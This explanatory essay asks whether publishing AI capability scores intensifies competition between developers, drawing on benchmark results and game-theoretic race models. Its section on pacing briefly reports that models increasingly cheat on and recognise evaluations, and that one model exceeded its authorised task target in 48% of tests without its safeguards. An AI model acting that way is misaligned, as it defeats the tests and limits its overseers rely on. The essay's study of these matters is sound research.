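# Does publishing AI capability assessments intensify the race between developers?

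## What is published about AI capabilities, and how it could affect a race

AI companies, independent testers and government institutes regularly publish results that show what new AI models can do. These include exam scores, rankings, and findings that a model can carry out a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network. Buyers, investors and officials read these results. So do rival developers, which raises the question of whether publication makes them compete harder.

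Many people who study AI describe the competition between developers as a race. EA Forum's *AI race*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines an AI race as a competition between teams to develop advanced AI first. Such a race is dangerous because a team can improve its chance of winning by relaxing its safety precautions, and the prize is large enough to tempt it. The entry also describes news about rivals' capabilities as an information hazard, meaning true information that can cause harm by becoming known. It bases this on an early mathematical model, which implies that such news raises the risk of disaster.

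### Who tests AI models and publishes the results

A capability assessment is a test of what an AI model can do. Most are benchmarks, which score many models on the same fixed set of tasks so that testers can compare them. General benchmarks cover abilities that buyers want, such as mathematics and programming. Tests for dangerous capabilities cover abilities that could do serious harm, such as exploiting flaws in software or helping to make a biological weapon. The two overlap, since a model that programs well can often attack software well.

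Developers are usually the first to publish assessments of their models. On launch day, a company releases an announcement and often a system card, a long document that reports the model's results on tests of ability, danger and behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for one of its 2026 models, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. It also states that the model met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's own safety rules. That statement warns network defenders and also shows competitors how far OpenAI has got.

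Independent testers run their own assessments. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks hundreds of models and combines many benchmarks into one scale. Artificial Analysis, a company, compares models on quality and price for people choosing one. METR, a nonprofit, is best known for estimating the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in hours of human work. Some of these groups run leaderboards, public tables that rank models by score or by users' preferences.

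Governments also have testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They focus on security risks, often get access to models before release, and publish some of their findings. Outside testers of all kinds mostly depend on companies' goodwill. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says that companies give access to private models voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

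A developer and a tester can report very different scores for the same model. ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), the foundation recorded 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own system. OpenAI's announcement gave the higher score. A rival who compared that score with its own on the standard setup would badly misjudge the gap between the two models.

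### How close the leaders look

In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous record. Less than a week later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) placed OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2 on the same index.

Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points amount to roughly four months of progress and one point to less than four weeks. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, ran from 145.3 to 148.5. If the newest scores are about as uncertain, a difference of a point or two between leaders is almost no evidence of which model is better.

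Developers also don't hold the lead for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed in first place for about a year after its release in March 2023, but Epoch AI finds that no later model led for much more than three months.

Other testers rank the same two models in a different order. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Fable 5.2. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance, but judge it poor at software engineering. An overall score can hide this unevenness. The previous two leading models showed the same pattern. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scores two points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points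 lower on software.

### Speed, care and a two-company example

Competition can lead a developer to work faster or to take less care, and discussions of racing often conflate the two. A developer that works faster buys more chips, hires more people, and moves researchers onto the next model, so a given capability arrives earlier. A developer that takes less care shortens safety tests, weakens safeguards, or releases a model before anyone understands it well. Either change can happen without the other. For example, a company with new funding can train faster and still run every test, and a company can drop tests to save money without finishing any sooner.

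Development speed and safety are linked because testing takes time. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. Faster development can also reduce safety across the whole field even if no company cuts any tests, because safety researchers have fewer months to work on each generation of models.

A small example shows how a company can end up cutting tests it would prefer to run. Companies A and B have equally good models almost ready. Each can run its full safety tests, which take three months, or cut them to a week. The market is worth 10. If the companies release together, they split it, and if one releases first, it takes the whole market. Cutting tests costs a company an average of 2 in accidents and repairs. The table's third column gives A's return in this market. The fourth gives its return in a market where some buyers wait for the tested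 model and a few, put off by the untested one, buy nothing.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's return if the first takes everything | A's return if some buyers wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full tests | Full tests | 5 | 5 |
| Cuts tests | Full tests | 8 | 4 |
| Full tests | Cuts tests | 0 | 2 |
| Cuts tests | Cuts tests | 3 | 3 |

When the first company takes everything, A earns more by cutting its tests, whether or not B does the same. If B tests, A earns 8 by cutting and 5 by testing. If B cuts, A earns 3 by cutting and 0 by testing. B faces the same payoffs, so both cut and each earns 3, although each would earn 5 if both tested. Economists call this an equilibrium because neither company gains by changing its choice alone. A would still cut if it learned that B was level or slightly behind, but not if it learned that B was much more than three months behind, because A could then finish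 its tests and still release first.

The market with patient buyers has two equilibria, one in which both companies test and one in which both cut, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A puts the chance that B will cut at *p*, full testing earns A 5 − 3*p* on average and cutting earns it 4 − *p*, so A cuts when *p* is above one half. News that moves A's estimate across one half therefore changes how carefully A tests. A published score that suggests B is hurrying towards release could raise the estimate, and good evidence that B always completes its tests could lower it.

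### How publication could sharpen competition

Published assessments could intensify the race most directly by showing developers where they stand against rivals. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 168 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. The three companies were therefore within three points of each other, or about eleven weeks of progress at the recent rate. A manager at Google could conclude that one good release would put the company in first place, and a manager at Anthropic could conclude that the company would lose its lead after one slow quarter. A developer that stops releasing better models also falls quickly in a public ranking. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* records that this Anthropic model ranked second of 148 when it came out in November 2025; it has since dropped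 to 61st of 240.

A benchmark also gives developers a specific target, such as a percentage on a named test rather than "better at mathematics", and makes progress easy to report to management. It is less clear how much this improves real capability. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that developers sometimes train a model to the benchmark. Amin Karbasi of the technology company Cisco raised the same suspicion with Axios about tests on which every model scores 95%. Such training raises scores faster than abilities, but it could still make rivals hurry because they see the score and have to guess at the ability.

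Published results could also affect the race by influencing where customers and investors put their money. Companies present their results to customers as reasons to buy. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, offers businesses and developers "frontier performance" at lower cost. Independent rankings make switching easier, because buyers can compare products without testing them. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1 on its main index at about 40% of the cost per task, a finding that a purchasing department can act on within a week. Investors who cannot judge a model themselves can use the same rankings, and their money pays for the chips that train the next model. If a small lead in a ranking brings in a large share of customers and capital, developers have a stronger incentive to gain each point and to spend less time on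 testing.

Finally, officials can read scores as a contest between countries. Epoch's public data list each model's score beside its developer's country. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best on Epoch's cybersecurity scale was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart report that it scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier, though they advise caution with some of the cyber scores, which rest on only a few tests. Officials in Washington could see that gap as a reason to protect their lead, and officials in Beijing as a reason to catch up. This route probably has the highest stakes because, according to EA Forum, a race between governments could make conflict between great powers more likely.

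### How publication could calm competition

Without reliable results, developers and governments have to plan on rumour, and cautious planners overestimate their rivals' progress. Published tests can correct this. Epoch's trials, for example, would partly reassure a company that believed a competitor's model could already do the work of its research staff. Hong gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. The reassurance is limited because the trials covered only models that Epoch could access.

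Results can also discourage competitors who are far behind. A developer that believes it is two years behind may give up on the frontier and sell something cheaper or more specialised, which leaves fewer companies under pressure to cut corners. This requires a visible gap, and the October scores show hardly any gap between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Even where there is a gap, a company that does not want to quit may decide that skipping tests is its only chance of catching up.

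The most ambitious hope is that competitors could use assessments to check each other's restraint. If several developers agreed to develop capabilities no faster than safety work advances, an approach called pacing, each would want evidence that the others were complying. A model that scored far above an agreed level would be evidence of a breach. But a capability score reveals little about how careful a developer is, so rivals would also need other results, such as those OpenAI published on whether its models stay within the limits of a task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Even results like these depend on models behaving honestly during the test, and Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat and learn to recognise when they are being evaluated.

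### What rivals would know anyway

The effect of publication on a race depends on how much more rivals know when results are public than they would if nobody published them. The fact that rivals read leaderboards is not enough to show an effect, because they might have learned the same thing some other way.

Competitors would mostly learn what a released model can do even if no assessment were published. Any of them can open an account, run private tests and have a good idea of the model's strengths within days. A public score saves them some work and lets each company know that all the others have seen the same number. Publication is most useful to people without the staff to run tests, including most customers, investors and officials. For released models, it therefore probably affects the race more through money and state rivalry than by directly informing other laboratories.

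Even tests of a released model can miss some of the capability its developer has. Anthropic built safeguards into Claude Fable 5 that sometimes redirect a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, which tested the model before launch, saw this happen on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. The resulting score describes the product customers buy and may understate the underlying model's ability. Independent testers could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 at all, because Anthropic did not release it to the public.

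The question is hardest for internal models, which a company has built but not released. Outsiders cannot test them unless the company gives access, so a published result can tell rivals a lot that they did not know. Some models are partly released. Mantell and Stewart note that Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and released it publicly on 13 October, so for about two weeks only some outsiders could try it. The public also has reasons to want results on internal models. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues in remarks quoted by Axios that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, long before any customer sees it.

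Rivals can still learn something about a developer's capabilities when its scores are private. They hear rumours, hire each other's staff and watch who is buying chips. They also see what internal models produce. In November, Linford (2026) reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had, by the third day, proved a conjecture in quantum computing that had stood since 2008. Every competitor could learn from the news that Anthropic had a model capable of this. A benchmark score would have added some precision, though it is hard to say from outside how much that would have changed anyone's plans.

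## One-shot race models: when knowing a rival's capability raises the risk

Theorists can use a mathematical model to compare the same race with capability scores published and with them hidden, which nobody can do with a real race. They keep the competitors and the prize the same, change only what each competitor knows, and calculate how much care each would take. In the simplest of these models, called one-shot models, every competitor chooses its level of safety once, without seeing what the others choose, and then the race ends.

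The EA Forum's warning about news of rivals' capabilities draws on an early model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster.

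A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, the amount a team loses when a rival succeeds instead. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model and gives the example of *e* = 0.4, where a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster.

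The maximum capability, μ, determines how much cutting corners can affect who wins. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, that rarely changes the winner. If μ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the strongest keeps its own.

### How much care teams take

Armstrong and his co-authors work out the model's equilibrium for three states of knowledge.

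In the no-information case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same safety level *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *es*, because the team gets *s* instead of the (1 − *e*)*s* it would have got from an equally careful rival's victory. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of races that the team would have won anyway. The gain, ε*es*/μ, equals the loss, ε/*n*, when *s* = μ/(*en*).

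In the **private-information** case, each team knows its own capability, *x*, but only the range of its rivals'. In equilibrium, each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, in proportion to *x*, so stronger teams take more care. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the rule is *s* = *x*/2. If the rival follows this rule, its score is half its capability and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A team with capability *x* and safety *s* therefore wins with probability *x* − *s*, and its expected return is *s*(*x* − *s*), which is highest at *s* = *x*/2.

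Under **public information**, every team knows every team's capability, and the outcome depends on the gap between the top two, Δ (delta). The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. Winning that way earns it slightly less than *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety, while letting the leader win earns it (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can raise its safety to *s* = Δ/*e*, where these two amounts are equal. Above that level, the runner-up would overtake.

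The table gives the results for any number of teams. Safety never exceeds 1, and the risk is an average over all the capabilities the teams might draw.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*), or 0 if μ ≥ *en* |
| Own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*μ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if μ < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)μⁿ] |
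| Every capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if μ < *e*; otherwise add (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ] to this |

### When publicity raises the risk and when it lowers it

With two teams, the formulas give these risks:

| Enmity, *e* | Maximum capability, μ | No information | Private | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
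| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

At *e* = 1 and μ = 2, making capabilities public raises the risk of disaster from 0.33 to 0.42. A leader with capability 1.6 that knows only its own capability chooses safety 0.8, whatever its rival's capability. If capabilities are public and the rival has 0.4, the gap is 1.2 and the leader can be completely safe. If the rival has 1.5, the gap is 0.1 and the leader cuts its safety to 0.1, which means a 90% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible pairs, the increase in risk from near ties is larger than the reduction from wide gaps.

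As capability matters more (higher μ), the risk under public information grows relative to the risk under private information. Under private information, only weak teams are careless, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Under public information, the leader is careless whenever the runner-up is close, however strong both are. Raising μ from 2 to 10 cuts the risk from 0.33 to about 0.01 under private information, but only from 0.42 to about 0.10 under public information.

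At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, publicity instead lowers the risk, from 0.78 to 0.67. Even the strongest possible team would choose a safety level of only 0.33 if it didn't know its rival's capability. Publicity shows a leader how far ahead it is, so it can choose a higher level when its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3, for example, it can raise its safety level to 0.6.

This makes the model's result more qualified than its reputation suggests. Armstrong and colleagues write in the abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities, but in the body they say that public information can be safer than private when enmity and μ are both low, and that teams might then be encouraged to share more. The abstract of the 2016 journal version repeats the general claim on the condition that the results persist in more realistic models. Bostrom's *Strategic implications of openness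 in AI development* (2017) lists openness about capability only as a possible cause of tighter competition.

The race model's safest state, in which teams know nothing, requires each team to be ignorant of its own capability. The 2013 paper treats this as a fair description of AI research at the time, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI was to build. A developer that tests its own AI system has already left that state before it publishes anything. Publishing the score corresponds to moving from private to public information, which can either raise or lower the risk in the model.

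Enmity is probably easier to change than μ, which depends largely on the technology. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest joint projects, shared discoveries and agreement on common aims. Bova and his co-authors study a pledge by every developer to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. If the winner gives away half its prize, and all the developers value the recipients as much as their own success, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. With two teams and μ = 2, this cuts the public-information risk from 0.42 to 0.23. Bova and his co-authors also find that companies rarely want to withdraw the pledge after learning each other's capabilities.

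### Why the low-enmity result is fragile

The last row of the table looks wrong because at *e* = 0.01 the teams hardly care who wins, yet under private information they run a 67% risk of a disaster that is as bad for them as for everyone else. As enmity approaches zero, the risk under public information disappears, but the risk under private information stays at about 0.67. At exactly zero, though, complete safety is an equilibrium, since no team gains by winning.

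This happens because the teams' scores bunch together. When *e* is very small, the private-information rule is close to *s* = *x*, so each team spends nearly all its capability on safety and ends with a score just above zero. At *e* = 0.01 and μ = 0.5, every score lies between 0 and about 0.005, so the weakest team could overtake the strongest by giving up half a percentage point of safety. Winning is worth almost nothing, but it also requires giving up almost no safety, and the two effects cancel out. If the teams chose safer and less bunched levels, one of them would gain by undercutting the others on safety.

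The reasoning is correct within the model, but it requires competitors who are certain that a tiny advantage will win. It also explains part of the benefit of making capabilities public when enmity is low, because keeping them private is so dangerous in that case. The low-enmity result is therefore weak evidence that friendly competitors should publish their scores.

The assumption that the highest score always wins also produces an equally extreme result under public information. When two teams are equally capable, Δ is zero and the leader's safety is zero for any enmity above zero. Disaster would therefore be certain even if the two companies had almost no enmity toward each other.

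### Adding luck to the race

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption but keeps most of the earlier model. It describes two states racing for a military technology, which could be advanced AI. A higher score improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Each state wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where lead is its score minus its rival's and *m* is decisiveness, a measure of how surely a small lead wins. At *m* = 0, both states are equally likely to win. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

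Luck makes a near tie much less dangerous. When two competitors are level, cutting safety by a small ε raises the chance of winning by *m*ε/4, and each extra win is worth *es*. The cost is again a greater risk in the half of races that the competitor would have won anyway, or ε/2. These balance at *s* = 2/(*me*), which gives the following results at an enmity of 0.9:

| Decisiveness, *m* | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety when exactly level |
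| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 55% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.56 |
| 7 | 67% | 0.32 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |
| No luck | 100% | 0 |

Luck also removes the odd result at low enmity. A small cut in safety now adds only slightly to a developer's chance of winning, even when the scores are close, so developers return to complete safety as enmity approaches zero.

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a race is at least as safe when competitors know nothing as when each knows only its own capability. Whether private or public information is safer depends on decisiveness. In one case they plot, with μ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, public information is safer when *m* is below about 6, and private information is safer above that.

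They explain the switch through the wide-gap and near-tie effects. When capabilities are public, some competitors learn that they are far apart and compete less, while others learn that they are close and cut safety to win. As luck plays a larger role, close competitors who can see each other quickly become more careful, because a small cut in safety no longer decides the race. Competitors who can't see each other respond more slowly, since a weak one still doesn't know whether it is behind. They conclude that disclosure is useful early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which research path will work, and dangerous near the end.

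### Checking the reversal

Two parts of this result need correcting. One is small. Emery-Xu and his co-authors print a condition for when publicity raises the risk in a race without luck: μ > [(1 + *e*)³ + *e*²]/(3*e*). The cube appears to be a misprint for a square. With two teams and μ of at least 1 + *e*, the private risk is (1 + *e*)²/(3μ²) and the public risk is *e*/μ − *e*²/(3μ²). The public risk is larger when 3*e*μ − *e*² > (1 + *e*)², or

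μ > [(1 + *e*)² + *e*²]/(3*e*).

At an enmity of 0.9, the threshold is 1.64 with the square and 2.84 with the cube. The formula applies at that enmity only when μ is at least 1.9, which is above 1.64, so publicity raises the risk everywhere in the formula's range. The plotted case of μ = 1.44 is outside that range, and its private risk follows the other formula in the table. The private and public risks there are both 0.49, so publicity would make almost no difference in a race without luck, and the two curves, which cross at about *m* = 6, must come together again as *m* grows.

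The other problem is more serious because it affects the switch. The solution for private information doesn't match the model's own rule for winning. Under that rule, with *m* = 2 and enmity 1, cutting safety by 0.1 raises the chance of winning by at most 0.05. A competitor with even odds at full safety expects a payoff of 0.50. If it makes that cut, it expects at most 0.55 × 0.9, or 0.495, so it has no reason to do so. Yet with μ = 1.44, the published formula has a competitor of middling capability choose safety of only about 0.78.

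The mismatch arises because the published formula for private risk adds luck to a rival's capability before the rival chooses its safety, while the public-information calculation adds luck afterwards, to the final scores, as the model describes. If luck is added to the final scores in both cases, the private risk for the plotted values and *m* = 4 is roughly a quarter, rather than 0.36, and the public risk is 0.31. Publicity is therefore riskier at a level of luck where Emery-Xu and his co-authors find it safer.

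This means the paper gives little support to the claim that publicity is safer in all but highly decisive races, but it doesn't show that publicity is riskier at every level of luck. The paper's account of the two effects and its finding that luck reduces the temptation to cut corners when competitors are close still hold.

### What the models leave out

Capability is fixed in both models. A team that learns it is behind can't hire more people, buy more chips, start a larger training run, or drop out and spend its money elsewhere. The models can therefore show whether publishing scores makes teams less careful, but not whether it speeds up development. Emery-Xu and his co-authors acknowledge part of this limitation, noting that they take budgets and the decision to enter the race as given.

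These models also give each competitor only one move, so none can watch a rival and make its own restraint depend on what the rival does. Models with many moves allow this, which can change the result. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, two tied companies may both pause.

Nobody outside the race acts either, so there is no regulator to delay a release and no customer who prefers a tested product. Private buyers with that preference were enough to create a safe equilibrium in the earlier two-company example. Some outsiders can act only if they know what an AI model can do, so leaving them out removes a main benefit of publication while keeping its drawback.

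The models also leave out the safety benefits of testing. Each team knows exactly how safe any choice of *s* will be, so it never needs to find out whether its system is dangerous and loses nothing by remaining ignorant of its own capability. A real developer that doesn't test its model can't tell which precautions to take. The models rank "no information" as safest because of its effect on competition, so the ranking isn't a reason to stop testing.

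In the basic version of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and his co-authors also consider a version in which overall safety depends partly on the loser. The risk is higher in this version because the loser is usually the weaker competitor and takes less care, and because each side bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. This version seems closer to AI, where a company in third place can still release a harmful model.

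Even the danger of a near tie depends on how a model represents the follower. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, knowledge grows over time, and states choose between deploying a risky technology now and waiting to understand it. If rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower avoids the technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower is capable, it deploys the technology while it is behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A moderate gap could therefore be more dangerous than a tie for very hostile rivals. Publishing a score that reveals such a gap would not have the calming effect that the one-shot models predict for wide gaps.

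In a summary for the EA Forum, Emery-Xu and his co-authors observe that, contrary to the earlier model's prediction, leading AI laboratories regularly publish capability results and still invest heavily in safety research. This counts against the extreme prediction that evenly matched competitors take no care at all, but it can't show whether they would take more care if the results were secret. In the same post, Emery-Xu and his co-authors warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

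### What a near tie on a public index would imply

In November 2026 Epoch AI placed the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models roughly level on its index. Applying the race models to such a result requires converting index points into the units those models use, in which a lead of 1 is the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If full precautions take three months, as in the two-company example, one index point (just under four weeks of progress) is a lead of about 0.29.

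In a race without luck, a leader with that advantage would choose safety of about 0.32 at an enmity of 0.9, and about 0.95 at an enmity of 0.3. If the two competitors were level, safety would fall to zero in both cases. With a five-point lead, the leader would choose complete safety. The results are less extreme with *m* = 4 and enmity 0.9. The one-point leader would then choose about 0.67 and its follower about 0.48, while two level competitors would each choose 0.56. These figures show how sensitive the models are, but they are not forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness for AI companies and the three-month figure is only an illustration.

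Published scores are also much less accurate than the models assume. Epoch's confidence interval for o3 spanned about twelve weeks of progress. If full precautions take three months, an error of that size covers nearly the whole range from a tie, where the model without luck predicts that developers take no precautions, to a lead long enough to finish every test. A developer that treated a one-point difference as exact could cut precautions when it had time to spare, or feel secure when its rival was level.

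An index also measures finished AI systems, whereas capability in the race models means the ability to win the rest of the race, which depends on chips, staff, research methods and internal AI systems. Two companies with equal scores could be far apart in all of these, and the tie would then make the race look closer than it is. Rivals can test released systems themselves, so publishing another score moves the race only slightly from private towards public information. Publishing a reliable result on an internal system would move it much further. In a decisive race between hostile companies, such a result would be most dangerous if it showed that a rival believed to be behind had caught up.

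## Models over time: when seeing a rival makes restraint possible

In a long race, unlike in the one-shot models, developers can respond to each other's decisions. A company might slow down in the hope that its rival will notice and slow down too. Information about rivals can therefore make restraint possible, as well as give developers a reason to hurry.

Whether openness makes restraint possible depends largely on what a rival can see. A score shows what a model could do when tested. A decision to stop or slow down shows what a company is doing about its next model. Knowing the methods behind a model lets a rival build something similar. Most published assessments contain only scores, but the strongest theoretical results in favour of openness assume that competitors see each other's decisions, unreleased capabilities or methods.

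### Why a visible stop limits the race

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. The risk comes from developing the technology, not using it, so once both companies stop, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

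Suppose that each company sees at once when the other stops. If one company stops, the other weighs the percentage gain in profits from further work against the risk of disaster. If another month of work would raise its profits by 5% and carry a 2% risk of disaster, it continues. As the technology becomes more dangerous, the risk catches up with the gain, and the company stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that the race never goes past the point where a company would stop if its rival were equally advanced and had already stopped.

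The argument works backwards from that point. At the ceiling, company A knows that if it stops, B will see this, find itself alone in the race, and stop too. Stopping would therefore leave the two level in a safe market. Continuing would at best give A a lead over a rival that stands still, and at the ceiling even that isn't worth the risk. B reasons the same way, so neither goes further.

Competition can still push companies further than they would go alone. With one set of numbers from the paper, a company whose rival never got started would stop after about 1.9 units of development, while two competitors could go on to 3.5. But the two competitors do stop, even though they are exactly level for most or all of the race, and being level makes disaster certain in the one-shot model without luck.

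### When news of a stop travels slowly

If each company learns what the other is doing only after a delay, a company that stops first falls behind as its rival's product improves. The risk of disaster also continues, because the rival is still advancing the frontier. When the delay is long enough, a company never gains by stopping first, and there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. Equilibria in which both stop also exist, so a long delay makes such a race possible but not inevitable.

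When detection is fast, both companies stop, but each would prefer to stop second, so they may hold out past the ceiling. The only reward for holding out is the extra profit a company earns before it notices that its rival has stopped, and every day that both delay harms them both. So when detection is fast, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average detection delay.

If the unit of time is a year, companies in the paper's main numerical example discount future profits at 10% a year, and a race brings disaster after one year on average. An average detection delay of a week then limits the expected overshoot to about five months, and a delay of a day limits it to about 15 days. These limits are for the worst equilibrium, so the actual overshoot could be much smaller.

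If each company is sure that the other would respond to a stop, endless racing is an equilibrium in this example only when news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. Disaster is so likely that racing forever is worth only about 1.2 years of current profit, while a joint stop is worth 10 years of it, so a company should take even a small chance of getting a joint stop.

### When companies doubt each other

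The speed of detection matters much more when a company suspects that its rival would never stop racing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each company is either willing to stop when that is in its interest or determined to race whatever happens, and that neither knows the other's type.

The outcome then depends on trust, meaning how probable each company thinks it is that the other is willing. With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With intermediate trust, willing companies can all stop on the same date, but they can also race forever because none of them would stop first. With high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Two willing companies might still race forever, but the maximum probability of this falls to a quarter of its previous value each time the odds that the rival is willing double.

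Faster detection can move companies from the intermediate zone to the low one. The table shows why, using the same numerical example and a company that puts the chance of a willing rival at 8.3%. Payoffs are in years of current profit.

| Average delay in detecting a stop | Stop on a common date | Wait until the rival has stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
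| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

When news of a rival takes three years to arrive, a company does better by stopping on the common date than by waiting to check that its rival has stopped. When news takes one year, a company loses so little by waiting that each would rather let the other stop first, and neither stops on the common date. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so both race. When news takes three months, stopping first is better than racing, so one company can stop and the other can follow. The first change comes at an average delay of about 28 months, and the second at about 7 months.

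The recovery is only partial. With a three-month delay, the probability that two willing companies race forever can still be as high as 56%, and even with instant news it can be as high as 30%. If trust is below about 5%, even instant detection doesn't prevent the race. In this example, faster news does harm only when trust is between about 7% and 12%.

These results assume that companies can't restart once they stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that if they could, the threat of resuming could keep a race going beyond the ceiling or enforce a stop well before it. The results also change if a technology stays dangerous after development ends. A company that faces the risk even if it stops cares only about how much more risk it would add by continuing, so a severe but steady danger wouldn't stop it.

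### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, companies can pause and resume, and each chooses its speed at every moment, from zero to a maximum. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises steadily at a fraction *g* of that maximum speed. Disaster can happen at any time while the more capable company is above the threshold, but not while it is at or below it. If that company is above the threshold, a pause removes the danger only once the threshold has caught up.

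The paper compares two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing company always develops at full speed. Under pacing, a company that is behind catches up at full speed, and the leader may wait for it. Once the two are level at the threshold, both advance as fast as safety does. If they are level but slightly above the threshold, they pause. If they are far above it, they race, because safety would take too long to catch up.

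Suppose that full-speed development raises a company's profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. The disaster rate then determines which strategies can be equilibria. (If the rate varies, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.)

| Disaster rate above the threshold | Racing | Pacing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Yes | No |
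| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the companies get when both race rather than pace. If the disaster rate is below this, they prefer racing even to guaranteed cooperation. The upper cutoff is the growth a company gives up by slowing down alone. If the disaster rate is above this, a leader gains by slowing for a while even when its rival always races.

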